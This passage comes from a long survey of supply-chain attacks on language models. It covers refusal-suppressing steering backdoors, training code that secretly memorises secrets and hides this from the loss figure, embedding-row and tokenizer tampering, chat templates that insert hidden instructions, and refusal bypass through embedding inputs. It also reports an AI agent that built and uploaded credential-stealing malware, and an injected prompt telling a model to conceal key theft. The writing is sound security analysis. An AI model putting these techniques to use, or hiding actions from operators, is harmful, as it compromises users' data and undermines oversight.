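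Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, used this to build a hidden switch into two small models, Phi-3 mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They wrote 100 harmful prompts that the models refused and generated 100 harmless ones that the models answered. They used the difference between the average internal vectors for the two sets to construct one fixed vector that suppresses refusal. In the altered graph, a secret phrase at the start of a prompt makes the model apply this vector. The change acts inside the decoder layers, at the points where the model rescales its vectors, and leaves the embedding step unchanged.

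The alteration raised the share of harmful AdvBench test requests that the models answered from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2, although the paper's abstract gives a single figure of 60%. It also made responses about 1.2% slower, adding 5 milliseconds to 400, which no user would notice.

ShadowLogic requires file access, and Schulz and colleagues note that the ONNX format has no built-in check that would reveal an altered graph. The attacker also needs text access to the finished service, or an accomplice who has it, because someone must type the secret phrase. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who wants a private way around the refusals of another organisation's model.

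It is less clear how well the alteration is hidden. Schulz and colleagues write in their introduction that they disguised the condition as a matrix multiplication, but the method they describe has an explicit branching operation, which would be easier to find. They report no scanner results and no benchmark of general ability, only that normal answers looked the same as before. They expect the same approach to work in other graph formats, such as Apple's CoreML and Intel's OpenVINO, but they tested it only in ONNX.

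### Steering code in vision-language models

The work of Briglia and colleagues, from July 2026, is the fullest test so far of a conditional change in ordinary model code. It covers models that process images as well as text. The attacker is a dishonest publisher, or someone who tampers with a publisher's files, and has no access to the victim's data, prompts or servers. Their formula is almost the same as ETTA's:

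altered vectors at layer i = φᵢ(x) + s · T(x)

The function T(x) is 1 if the prompt contains a trigger and 0 otherwise, and φᵢ(x) is the set of vectors after layer i. The vector s is fixed, whereas ETTA's δ(x) varies with the input. The researchers obtained s by comparing the model's average internal vectors on two small sets of examples, one with the behaviour they wanted and one without. For refusals, 32 examples of each kind were enough.

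In the first test, the trigger was meant to make the models refuse harmless questions about images. Qwen3-VL-8B refused every triggered question, and LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 98.7% on one dataset and 99.8% on the other. In the second test, both models judged every harmful image to be harmless when the trigger was present. In the third, the trigger made the models identify other makes of car as BMWs almost every time. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed at its original level in all three tests.

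These experiments come closer than SEP or ETTA to the case of an innocent user who gets a false answer, but the choice of trigger makes them less realistic. For the questions about images, the triggers were everyday words, and the researchers made sure every triggered prompt contained one. An operator whose own test questions contained such a word would probably notice that the model refused them all. A rare trigger would avoid this, but the attacker would then have to get it into the victim's prompts. For image generators, the researchers did use a rare trigger, a letter from another alphabet that looks identical to a Latin letter and seldom appears in English prompts. It caused the models to add nudity or violence to pictures, though the effect varied much more between models than it did for the questions about images. On one set of ordinary captions, the share of pictures with nudity rose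 by 18.9 percentage points in an older model and by 89.7 points in a newer one.

The paper also tested whether people can spot such code. Fourteen machine learning practitioners, most of them PhD students, compared clean and altered versions of the files that define two models. The added code made up 1% to 1.5% of each altered file. In the first 15 minutes, before any warning, nobody raised a security concern. Eight participants preferred the altered version of one model, and ten preferred the altered version of the other. The researchers then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One participant found it, in one of the two models.

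Fourteen people are too few for a reliable detection rate, and five minutes is short for a security review. But the participants were given only the relevant files and didn't have to search a whole repository. A quick read of unfamiliar model code therefore seems to be poor protection, which weakens the advice to read the code before turning on the trust setting.

### Model code that copies secrets into the model

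*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who wants to steal a company's private data. The company downloads a model that comes with custom code, fine-tunes it on private documents on a computer with no outside connection, and then offers the finished model to users. The attacker wrote the model's code but controls nothing else, and can only send ordinary text queries to the finished service.

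While the company trains the model, the attacker's code checks the incoming tokens for patterns typical of passwords, access keys and similar secrets. It makes the model memorise each secret it finds under a label, and the attacker later asks for the labels. A check code stored with each secret lets the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones. The attacker's code also excludes this extra training from the loss figure, the measure of error that engineers watch.

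Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in three datasets, where they made up about 0.37% of the tokens. The researchers recovered between 98.38% and 100% of the secrets exactly from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, while its performance on the intended task fell by less than 3%. The method has limited capacity. When secrets made up 0.68% of the tokens, recovery fell to 66.92%, though it was 84.79% with a larger Llama model. In a test on real company emails, the code located nearly 99% of the sensitive passages, but the researchers did not measure how many of those an attacker could later extract.

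Four scanning tools that look for dangerous code without running it raised no alerts about the added code. Li and colleagues also had two AI models audit the code, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. None of the audits identified the theft, and they typically described the code as unusual engineering. Training took 13.8% longer, which an engineer might notice but could easily attribute to the custom architecture. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person who carefully traced how data moves through the code might find the attack.

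This attack works through the training process and doesn't change the embeddings. Like changing the embedding step with code, it requires the victim to agree to run custom model code. It also shows what such code can achieve without a network connection.

### Would an attacker who can run code bother with vectors?

An obvious objection is that an attacker who can run code on the victim's machine has much better options, such as copying passwords and customer data or replacing the model's answers with any text. Compared with these, carefully adjusting the embeddings looks like a lot of work for a small result.

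The objection is correct for an ordinary deployment, where the model's process has internet access and holds credentials. An operator who discovers that untrusted code has run in such a process should worry about the credentials first. The success rates of SEP and ETTA have little effect on how serious the breach is.

The objection is weaker if the operator runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md*, the security policy of a popular program for running models, advises users always to do this with untrusted models. If the sandbox contains no secrets and has no network connection, malicious code has no secrets to steal and can't send data over the network. But the model's answers must still leave the sandbox to be useful, so code that changes them keeps its effect. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the answers even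 carried the stolen data. As they point out, a sandbox does not examine the calculations a model is allowed to perform.

PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, a program for serving models, warns that loading an untrusted model archive inside a container does not guarantee isolation, so an operator who relies on a container still has to consider ordinary theft.

Even in a perfect sandbox, the code could change the model's answers by simpler means than altering embeddings. It could return prepared text, but only on topics the attacker had prepared for, whereas an altered model writes a new answer to each request. A stronger option is to insert a jailbreak into the prompt. Text jailbreaks worked well against the models in SEP's comparison, so this might get the model to answer nearly as many otherwise refused requests as altering the embeddings would.

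Changing the vectors is easier to conceal than these alternatives. A line that opens a network connection or inserts an English sentence into the prompt looks out of place in a model file, while a line that adds one array of numbers to another looks like the code around it. The failed audits and the study with 14 reviewers both support this, but they tested other attacks. SEP would probably be easier to spot than those attacks because it has to include a list of harmful requests, possibly encoded, along with the code that matches them. ETTA as tested is even easier to spot because it consults GPT-4o over the internet.

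Graph files are the clearest exception to the objection. The standard ONNX operations calculate with arrays of numbers, and none of them opens a network connection or starts another program. An attacker who can alter only the graph can't steal credentials directly, so they would probably try to change the model's behaviour instead. Altered weights could also remove refusals, and would attract no more attention than a graph when loaded. The advantage of a graph is that the attacker can add an exact switch without training the model to recognise a trigger.

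### Is the embedding step special?

An attacker who can change the vectors between two steps of the calculation can use the same method at any layer. The embedding step is mostly a convenient place to do it. The token numbers are available there, and each vector still belongs to one token, so the attacker can alter the vector for "bomb" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. After a few layers, the vector at each position also contains information from the words before it. Every language model of this type has an embedding step, which makes the attack easier to reuse on different architectures.

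Later layers have an advantage that probably matters more to someone who wants to distribute an altered model. By then the model has combined the words of the request, and one fixed vector can suppress refusals for many different requests. On Llama 3.2 3B, ShadowLogic got the model to comply with 70% of its AdvBench requests using a single vector and no search for each prompt. ETTA reached 84.81% on the same model, but with up to 50 attempts at each request and GPT-4o as a guide. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have scored answers differently, but it suggests that a finished attack is harder to build at the embedding step.

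Among these papers, only Briglia and colleagues directly compared changes at the embedding step with changes in later layers. They used BLIP, a model that finds images to match a text query, and tried to shift the top search results from men to women. In the unaltered model, 15.2% of the top results showed women. At their preferred strength, a change at the embedding step raised this to 61.5%, and a change in the middle of the text encoder raised it to 65.1%. Search accuracy was also similar, at 12.9% and 11.7% respectively. They describe the effect of early changes as moderate and recommend the middle layer, but the difference in these numbers is small. Changes in the last layers shifted the results almost completely to women, but the search stopped finding the right images. It is unknown whether refusals in a chat model would follow the same pattern.

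Changing the embedding step might also help an attacker avoid detection. Briglia and colleagues built a detector that compares the vectors at each layer with those at the next and looks for unusual movements. In Qwen3-VL, it flagged all 500 triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of clean ones. In BLIP, it flagged 92.4% of altered queries and wrongly flagged 9.93% of clean ones. The attacks in those tests changed the vectors partway through the model, which causes a sudden jump between two layers. A change made before the first layer would cause no such jump, so the detector might be less likely to catch it, though nobody has reported testing this.

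For an operator, where an attacker changes the model's computation matters less than whether the attacker can modify its code or computation graph. Model code that can alter the embeddings can alter any later layer just as easily. Checking only the vectors that enter the first decoder layer would miss both ShadowLogic and the steering code in LLaVA and Qwen3-VL.

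## Changing the decoder's input without adding code

An operator can block SEP and ETTA by keeping the trust setting off, loading weights only from safetensors files and running genuine copies of standard software. But the vectors that reach the first decoder layer also depend on files the operator loads as data, and an attacker with file access can alter any of them. Some servers also accept ready-made vectors over the network.

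| Route | What the attacker supplies | What the victim must do | Can the change depend on the whole prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | Altered rows in the weights file | Load the weights | No, it is fixed for each token |
| Adapter with virtual tokens | A small file of vectors | Load the adapter in software that supports it | No, every prompt gets the same vectors |
| Tokenizer | An altered entry in a text file | Load the tokenizer | Hardly, it depends on the string that matches |
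| Chat template | A few extra lines in the template | Use the template that comes with the model | Yes |
| Embedding interface | Vectors sent to a server, with no file changed | Switch the interface on | Yes, the client chooses the vectors |

### Editing rows of the embedding table

Suppose an attacker adds a vector d to row r of the embedding table and changes nothing else. The lookup then gives

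e′_i = e_i + d if x_i = r, otherwise e_i

This resembles ETTA's formula, but the condition depends only on the token at position i. If two prompts both contain token r, the model fetches the same altered row for both. An attacker who edits the row for "bomb" therefore changes that token's embedding both in a request for a weapon and in a question about a bath bomb. A hook can alter the embedding in one prompt and leave the other unchanged. If the tokenizer splits a dangerous word into fragments, editing their rows also affects every harmless word that contains any of those fragments.

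The final answer can still depend on the rest of the prompt, because the decoder layers combine the altered vector with the others. But an attacker who edits only the table cannot change how those layers work. An attacker who wants a more complex condition can edit the decoder layers instead. The French security firm Synacktiv describes a threat model of this kind, in which a small edit to a model of 7 to 12 billion parameters makes it write insecure code when a trigger appears.

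The simplest condition is whether a particular token is present, and it needs no change to the decoder layers. The attacker picks a rarely used token and edits its row in the embedding matrix. Research on this idea began with models that classify text. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita and colleagues replaced the embeddings of certain words, a step they called embedding surgery, and also trained the model on poisoned examples, so that those words would control its classifications even after a victim had fine-tuned it. In one experiment, the trigger words were the names of five technology companies. Adding one of them to a negative sentence made the model classify it as positive every time, while accuracy on normal sentences was 92%.

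In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) altered only one row. They used BERT, an older model, to classify sentences, and adjusted the row of a rare word until sentences containing that word got the label they wanted. They report almost no failures. The method worked without any data from the victim's task, and the researchers kept the vector's length the same so that the row would not stand out. A sentence without the rare word gets exactly the same result as before, so a benchmark that lacks the word cannot reveal the edit.

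A chat model is a harder target than a classifier because it has to write a whole answer, whereas the altered row in BERT only had to push the result towards one of a few labels. The compression experiments of Kuratov's group suggest that one vector can carry enough information for an instruction, but they fitted each vector to a particular text and placed it at the start of the input. It is unknown how often editing one row would make a current chat model stop refusing. If the trigger is a rare token, someone has to type it, as with ShadowLogic's secret phrase. Using a company name as the trigger avoids this problem, but the operator may use that name in tests and discover the attack.

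### Shared tables and later training

Whether an edit stays silent without its token also depends on how the model calculates its output. At each step, the score for token j is

z_j = U_j · h

where h is the vector that comes out of the last layer and U is the output table. With separate tables, as in Llama 2, editing row r of E has no effect until token r appears. With shared tables, the score of token r changes by d · h at every step of every answer. The probabilities of all tokens add up to one, so the others shift slightly as well, and the edit is no longer perfectly silent.

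Fine-tuning may not undo an edit to an embedding row. Training adjusts an input row only when its token occurs in the training text, apart from the slight shrinking that some methods apply to all parameters. A company that fine-tunes on its own documents will therefore leave the row of a rare trigger almost unchanged, unless the model shares its input and output embedding tables. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes some backdoors made by training as easy to find by scanning the embedding layers or easy to erase by fine-tuning, but fine-tuning is less likely to erase an edit to a single row whose token never occurs in the training text.

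Recent research on decoder models has found a different use for one malicious row. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, studied developers who combine open-weight models with different vocabularies. To give a base model the tokens of a donor model, a developer needs new rows for them. Common tools express each donor row as a weighted sum of rows for tokens that both models have. They then apply the same weights to the base model's rows:

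donor row ≈ Σ β_j · (donor's row for shared token j)

new base row = Σ β_j · (base model's row for shared token j)

The attacker adds one token and its row to the donor's vocabulary. The shared tokens have different rows in the two models, so the same weights β can produce an unremarkable vector in the donor and a disruptive one in the base. The donor almost never writes the new token, but the base model writes it often after the transplant, because the new row scores highly against the last layer's usual output vectors.

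Liu and colleagues demonstrated this on 65 pairs of models. One donor, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, worked against 13 base models from five families, although each base model needed its own row. Merging the altered model's weights with a clean model's left the row unchanged. Fine-tuning with LoRA suppressed the token mainly on prompts that resembled the training data. The filters the researchers tried did not detect the token.

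The attack puts unwanted text in the model's answers, which could degrade a service or embarrass its operator, but it doesn't make the model comply with harmful requests. It takes effect only if someone transplants the altered vocabulary. Most operators never do this themselves, though they may download a model whose publisher did. Liu and colleagues name Arcee's SuperNova-Medius as a released model built with this kind of transplant. A string that keeps appearing in answers should be easy to notice before launch.

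### Virtual tokens in an adapter

An adapter is a small file that changes the behaviour of a model the user already has. LoRA adapters change the calculations in the decoder layers. Prompt tuning produces another kind of adapter, which contains learned vectors that the software puts before the prompt's embeddings. These vectors are called virtual tokens, although they don't correspond to any word or any row of the embedding table. Twenty of them for Llama 2 would take up 20 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 164 kilobytes, and a safetensors file can hold them without any code.

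*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists compromised adapters among supply-chain risks and notes that they can change a model's behaviour without modifying its base weights. A compromised adapter therefore gives an attacker the main advantage that Yuan's and Zhang's groups claim for their attacks, but requires only file access.

Virtual tokens are the same for every prompt, so they have no built-in way to activate only for certain prompts. However, the decoder layers process them together with the user's words, much as they would an operator's instruction, which can apply to some requests and not others. The closest evidence comes from Schwinn's group, which used a single fixed set of vectors to make a model comply with most of the unseen requests. Using an adapter would be harder, because its vectors would also accompany every harmless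 prompt, where a loss of quality could reveal the tampering.

The victim has to choose the adapter and run software that can load it. Support for prompt adapters may be shrinking in vLLM, a popular program for serving open-weight models. Red Hat marks the switch for them as deprecated in its list of vLLM options. An attacker who can persuade someone to load an adapter would probably do better with a LoRA adapter trained to remove refusals, which needs no unusual option.

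### Sending text to the wrong rows

A tokenizer's vocabulary is usually a readable text file that pairs strings with numbers, so anyone with a text editor can change it. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) claims to be the first study of this risk in open-source language models. Its attack plants triggers by editing the tokenizer's dictionary, without any training.

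NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* gives a simple example. The attacker assigns the word "deny" the number that belongs to "allow". When a user then types an instruction to deny all unauthorised users, the model receives an instruction to allow them. The attacker needs write access to the model repository or to the folder where the victim's machine keeps its downloaded copy. The attacker can also make the change while a company builds the container that its service runs in.

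This attack changes x_i in the lookup and leaves E alone. Every vector that reaches the decoder layers is still a row of the table, so a check that compared each vector with the table would pass. NVIDIA adds that logs of the input and output text may not be enough to explain the odd behaviour. An investigator would also need to record the token numbers.

The attacker can still only choose among existing embedding rows. Swapping "bomb" for a harmless word would avoid a refusal, but the model would answer a question about the harmless word. The swap would also apply everywhere the string appears. The rules for splitting text can match patterns longer than one token, which gives the attacker slightly more flexibility, but far less than a program would.

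The same file also controls how the model's output turns back into text, and tampering there may be more dangerous. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, published by the security company HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) gave three demonstrations, each changing the string attached to a single token. The first redirected web addresses through an attacker's server. The second turned a harmless command into one that deletes a file. The third added an extra tool call to every genuine one, and in a fuller version the extra call sent out passwords and access keys from the machine's settings. The method works with safetensors, ONNX and GGUF models. Fine-tuning a model normally leaves its vocabulary unchanged.

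These changes come after the decoder layers have finished, so they are not embedding manipulation, and safety training has no influence on them. The model outputs a harmless token and the software prints something else. This substitution happens every time the model uses the token, so there is no success rate to measure.

That regularity makes the attack easier to notice. The demonstration with the extra tool call altered a common punctuation mark, so the added text would presumably also appear in ordinary answers containing that mark. In the demonstration with the deleted file, the model named the destructive command in its report to the user. The theft of the keys stayed hidden only because the attacker's server sent back a prompt injection telling the model not to mention it. An agent that asks for approval before each tool call would have shown the user the extra call.

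### A template that adds instructions

A chat template can test the whole conversation, which none of the files above can do by itself. It is technically a program, but a properly restricted template engine lets it do little more than arrange text. A flaw in one popular package, llama-cpp-python, let templates run arbitrary code on the machine until the developers fixed it in 2024. The fix doesn't affect the backdoor built by Fogel and colleagues, because it uses only ordinary features of the template language.

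Their altered template works as follows:

T′(m) = payload + T(m) if the latest user message in m contains the trigger, otherwise T(m)

Here m is the conversation, T(m) is the text that the original template produces from it, and the payload is a hidden instruction from the attacker. The change to the template took fewer than ten lines. If a user's message contains the trigger, the payload appears at the top of the text, before the operator's instructions; otherwise the model receives T(m) unchanged. The triggers were polite or practical phrases that users might type unprompted, so the attacker didn't need to be present.

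The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions: with the original template and with the altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase. The payload was an instruction to give wrong but plausible answers.

| Model | Accuracy, clean template | Accuracy, altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
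| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

When only the trigger or only the altered template was present, accuracy stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on average. Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same prompt as the original template, so most of the difference probably comes from adding the trigger phrase to the question.

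Larger models in the Llama and Qwen2.5 families followed the hidden instruction more faithfully than smaller ones. Fogel and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following instructions, but acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation. If they are right, replacing a model with a more capable one would make this attack work better. The attack generally succeeded, but Qwen3 4B was a clear exception and still answered two thirds of the questions correctly.

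A second payload made the models include a link chosen by the attacker. They included it in 90% of cases when it was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded, and never without the trigger. The paper's conclusion gives mean success rates above 80%, which does not hold for the encoded links.

The choice of inference engine, the program that loads and runs the model file, made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests with three models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is expected, because all four engines run the template before passing any input to the model.

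### What the template did to agents

Fogel and colleagues then tested three models as agents with tools, using two public benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates tasks such as banking and email, and Agent Security Bench gives an agent a malicious tool alongside legitimate ones. In the triggered AgentDojo runs, the attacker succeeded in 60.9% of cases with Mistral 8B, 68.9% with GPT-OSS 20B and 19.2% with Qwen3 8B. Without the trigger or the altered template, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, Mistral 8B followed the payload in 83.0% of cases. GPT-OSS 20B did so in 33.5%, but it chose the malicious tool in 17.2% of cases even with an unaltered template.

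The researchers describe Qwen3's low attack success rate on AgentDojo as a side effect of its long written reasoning, which sometimes ran out of space or dealt only with the user's task. An operator might not care why the agent ignores the hidden instruction. The reasoning could also help detect attacks, because it explicitly mentioned the payload in every successful one.

Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack. Marking outside content as untrusted made no measurable difference on AgentDojo. Of the three defences tested on Agent Security Bench, two barely changed the attack's success rate against Mistral. The third reduced it to 36.2% but left the agent unable to complete any normal task. This isn't a fair test of the defences, because their designers built them for hostile emails and web pages and had no reason to distrust the template.

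Two demonstrations used real agent software. In the first, a web-browsing agent bought goods from a mock shop with invented card details. The template reacted to words in the checkout form, so the user didn't have to type a trigger. In all four triggered runs, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. It sent nothing in three runs that never reached the checkout. In the second demonstration, a coding agent added a link to a malicious script when asked to prepare an application for release, and the script later stole login data from someone who opened the application. Both demonstrations are small, but they test harm to an innocent user, which the embedding papers did not.

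The altered files also passed Hugging Face's automatic scans. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face said it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, said users are responsible for the models they download. Promptfoo's *Covert Template System Backdoor* lists another attack of this type, BadTemplate, which uses the tokenizer's configuration file, so repositories that don't use GGUF have the same weakness.

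### Why this resembles prompt injection

An attacker who edits the template adds words to the model's input, and the model looks up the embeddings for those words in an unaltered table. The model then follows the attacker's text as if the operator had written it, as in prompt injection. An ordinary injection needs only text access, but the text has to get into something the model reads while it is running. The template attacker has to persuade someone to load a file, after which the instruction can appear in every matching conversation.

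A filter that examines users' messages or retrieved documents misses the payload, because the template adds it later, though the payload would reach a filter or log placed after the template. The template can also surround the payload with the genuine markers for an operator's instruction. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) found that a forged marker added little to a bare instruction. But it accounted for most of the effect of a forged tool result, and of any forged turn when the operator had told the model to treat the user's text as data. Attackers who can't change the template can also imitate markers, because all 256 chat tokenizers in the paper's audit let ordinary text imitate at least some of them.

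Like SEP and ETTA, the template attack leaves the weights and the user's text unchanged, but it requires only file access. An attacker could also alter a token's row in the embedding table and have the template insert that token only when the trigger appears. This would change the vectors conditionally without any Python code. But few attackers would have a reason to do this, since plain words already worked on most of the models tested.

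### Servers that accept vectors

Hugging Face's Transformers library accepts vectors as an argument in a Python call, so normally only a program on the same machine can pass them in. A server can also accept vectors from remote clients. vLLM's *Prompt Embedding Inputs* explains how to do this through the plain text completion interface or the chat interface. Neither accepts vectors unless the operator starts the server with a particular flag. The documentation warns that vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server and that operators should enable the flag only for trusted users. It doesn't mention that clients could use the vectors to get around refusals.

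Two NVIDIA products offer the feature on the same terms. NVIDIA's *Reference Guide* for Dynamo, a system for running models across many machines, lists it as disabled by default. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, which covers its packaged model servers, describes a legitimate use in which a separate program converts text into embeddings and sends them to the model. The servers support this only when they use vLLM to run the model.

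A client of such a server can do remotely what Schwinn and colleagues did on their own machine. The client downloads the same open-weight model, finds vectors that suppress refusals, and sends them with a request. The operator's files still match the developer's release, so checking the download gives no protection. In vLLM's completion interface, the server applies no chat template to the vectors, so the client also chooses what replaces the operator's instructions. In the chat interface, the server adds the template itself, but the client can place vectors in any message, including a system message.

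A filter that reads incoming text has little to check here, because the dangerous part of the request may never exist as text. A filter on the model's answers works as usual. Schwinn's group didn't test the attack on a remote server, and vectors prepared on one copy of the model may be less effective if the operator has fine-tuned or compressed the server's copy. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason for the attack to fail, because the server passes the vectors to the same decoder layers.

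The attacker in this case is a client who wants an answer the model would refuse. Someone who can only send an email to the operator's customers can't supply vectors, unless the application forwards vectors from outsiders. The interface therefore makes jailbreaks easier but adds little to the risk of prompt injection.

Accepting vectors from clients also created a more conventional security problem. According to *CVE-2025-62164 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, vLLM versions from 0.10.2 up to but not including 0.11.1 did not properly check these vectors. A malformed input could make the server write outside its allotted memory, which could crash it and potentially let the client run code. The public database OSV, in *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10, on the assumption that the attacker has limited access to the service. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164*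 describes the interface as reachable without a login. The two entries may describe different setups, since an operator can require a key from each client.

Serving access could thus lead to code execution. NVD records the flaw as patched in version 0.11.1, but a later advisory, OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj*, states that the fix only made the feature optional and turned it off by default. If an operator of 0.11.1 turned it on, a client could still crash the server with a single request containing malformed vectors. NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* lists the missing check on these vectors as a problem in versions before 0.13.0. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, describes a flaw in some later versions before 0.26.0 that let simultaneous requests bypass the added check.

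## How a tampered model could reach someone through Hugging Face

Most of the attacks described so far require the victim to load a file the attacker wrote. A public hub is the obvious place to find victims, but publishing a tampered model is much easier than getting someone to use it.

Any user can upload a model to Hugging Face, which then scans the files automatically, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Of the five hubs the study compared, only OpenMMLab, a collection of 16 repositories, has maintainers review every contribution. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign of late November 2026 in which attackers used 175 Hugging Face accounts to host at least 3,501 pages. The pages led people looking for game cheats to software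 that steals passwords. The attackers also created at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. JFrog, the security company that found the campaign, thinks they expect each batch to last only a few days and prepare the next one in advance.

An attacker can get someone to load a tampered model by imitating a known repository, offering a more convenient copy of a known model, taking over a name that people already trust, or breaking into Hugging Face.

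### Imitating a known repository

In May 2026, the repository Open-OSS/privacy-filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and copied its description almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that, unlike the original, the copy told users to download the whole repository and run a script from it. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. On Linux and macOS, the script failed without any message.

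The repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The download count is harder to check, and HiddenLayer does not say how many people ran the script. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script that another account had uploaded on 24 April, almost two weeks earlier. Several were named after well-known model families such as Qwen and DeepSeek.

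This attacker didn't need the victim to turn on the trust setting or load a pickle file, because anyone who followed the instructions on the page would run the script themselves. Loading the repository through a standard library, with custom code switched off, would not have started the script.

HiddenLayer sells AI security products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*, so it has a commercial interest in such discoveries. But it published the addresses and file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents) that others need to check its findings, and it questioned the download count even though doing so makes the attack look smaller.

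JFrog found a more technical imitation on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, but the repository contained a program for stealing credentials. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested it. The person directing the agent is unknown.

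The repository had three ways to start the program. Its configuration pointed to custom Python code that would run if the user turned on the trust setting. The repository also included two malicious pickle files and a chat template written to escape the restricted engine that runs it. PyTorch 2.6 and later block those pickle files by default, and the Transformers library blocks the template's escape. With up-to-date versions of both, the program could start only if the user turned on the trust setting, although some other servers run templates without the same restrictions.

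Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's access keys to Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned so much about it. Five hours later, the same account published another model with code but no weights, and the hub showed no warning about it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims. Only two of the repositories were models meant for victims. Nine were tests of how software loads a tokenizer, and the other two seem to have been storage for stolen data. JFrog sells security software and supplies one of the scanners that Hugging Face uses, so it has a commercial interest here too.

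An attacker could deliver SEP or ETTA in the same way. The attacker in this case could have done so but used the code to look for credentials instead, as one would expect of someone who can run code on a victim's machine.

### Offering a more convenient copy

Many people don't have enough memory to run a developer's original files, so they use GGUF conversions, which Pillar Security says are 50% to 75% smaller. Third parties make many of these conversions, so users get used to downloading a famous model from an account they have never heard of. People also go to unknown publishers for models that don't refuse requests. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models on the hub in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored".

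Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026 for his Malspark project and found five malicious ones. To attract users, the publishers of all five offered GGUF files and advertised them as uncensored.

Two of the files came from an account named Mir2k. Both contained a trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer. The trojan was stored after the end of the weights, in a part of the file that software for running GGUF files doesn't read, and loading the model didn't start it. The chat template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command, and the trojan ran only if the user copied and ran that command.

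The other three came from an account named timdedid and contained no trojan. When a user's message included a very common phrase, the template added a false system instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Fogel and colleagues had tested this kind of attack in the lab, and Düzgün's discovery shows that someone has now tried it on the public.

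Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with normal templates and replaced the templates on 26 November. Copies downloaded before the replacement contain the trojan but not the instruction that starts it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*). Someone who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong, but could then have received the malicious version in an update.

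By 27 November, the five models had 2,428 downloads. Düzgün explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although he refers to more than 2,400 victims in his title. Nobody knows how many computers the trojan infected, but the number is probably much smaller, because a user of a Mir2k model also had to run an unexplained command.

Accounts differ on whether the five models are still available, mainly because they refer to different days. Düzgün found them online on 27 November, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) repeated this on 2 December, citing the original date. But Faisal (2026) reported in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* on 28 November that the hub had disabled all five after 2,807 downloads. Cornelißen checked the hub's API on 29 November and also found them disabled. Hugging Face therefore acted within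 about a day of Düzgün's report.

The removal didn't delete every copy. On 29 November, Cornelißen found one of the timdedid models on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. Its hash matched the malicious file's. Anyone who downloaded one of the five models before the removal also still has it.

A GGUF file has no place for Python code, so it can't carry the hooks that SEP and ETTA use. It could carry an edited embedding table, and the conversion would help hide the edit. Compression slightly changes most of the weights, so a converted file never matches the developer's release, and a difference in one row is not suspicious by itself.

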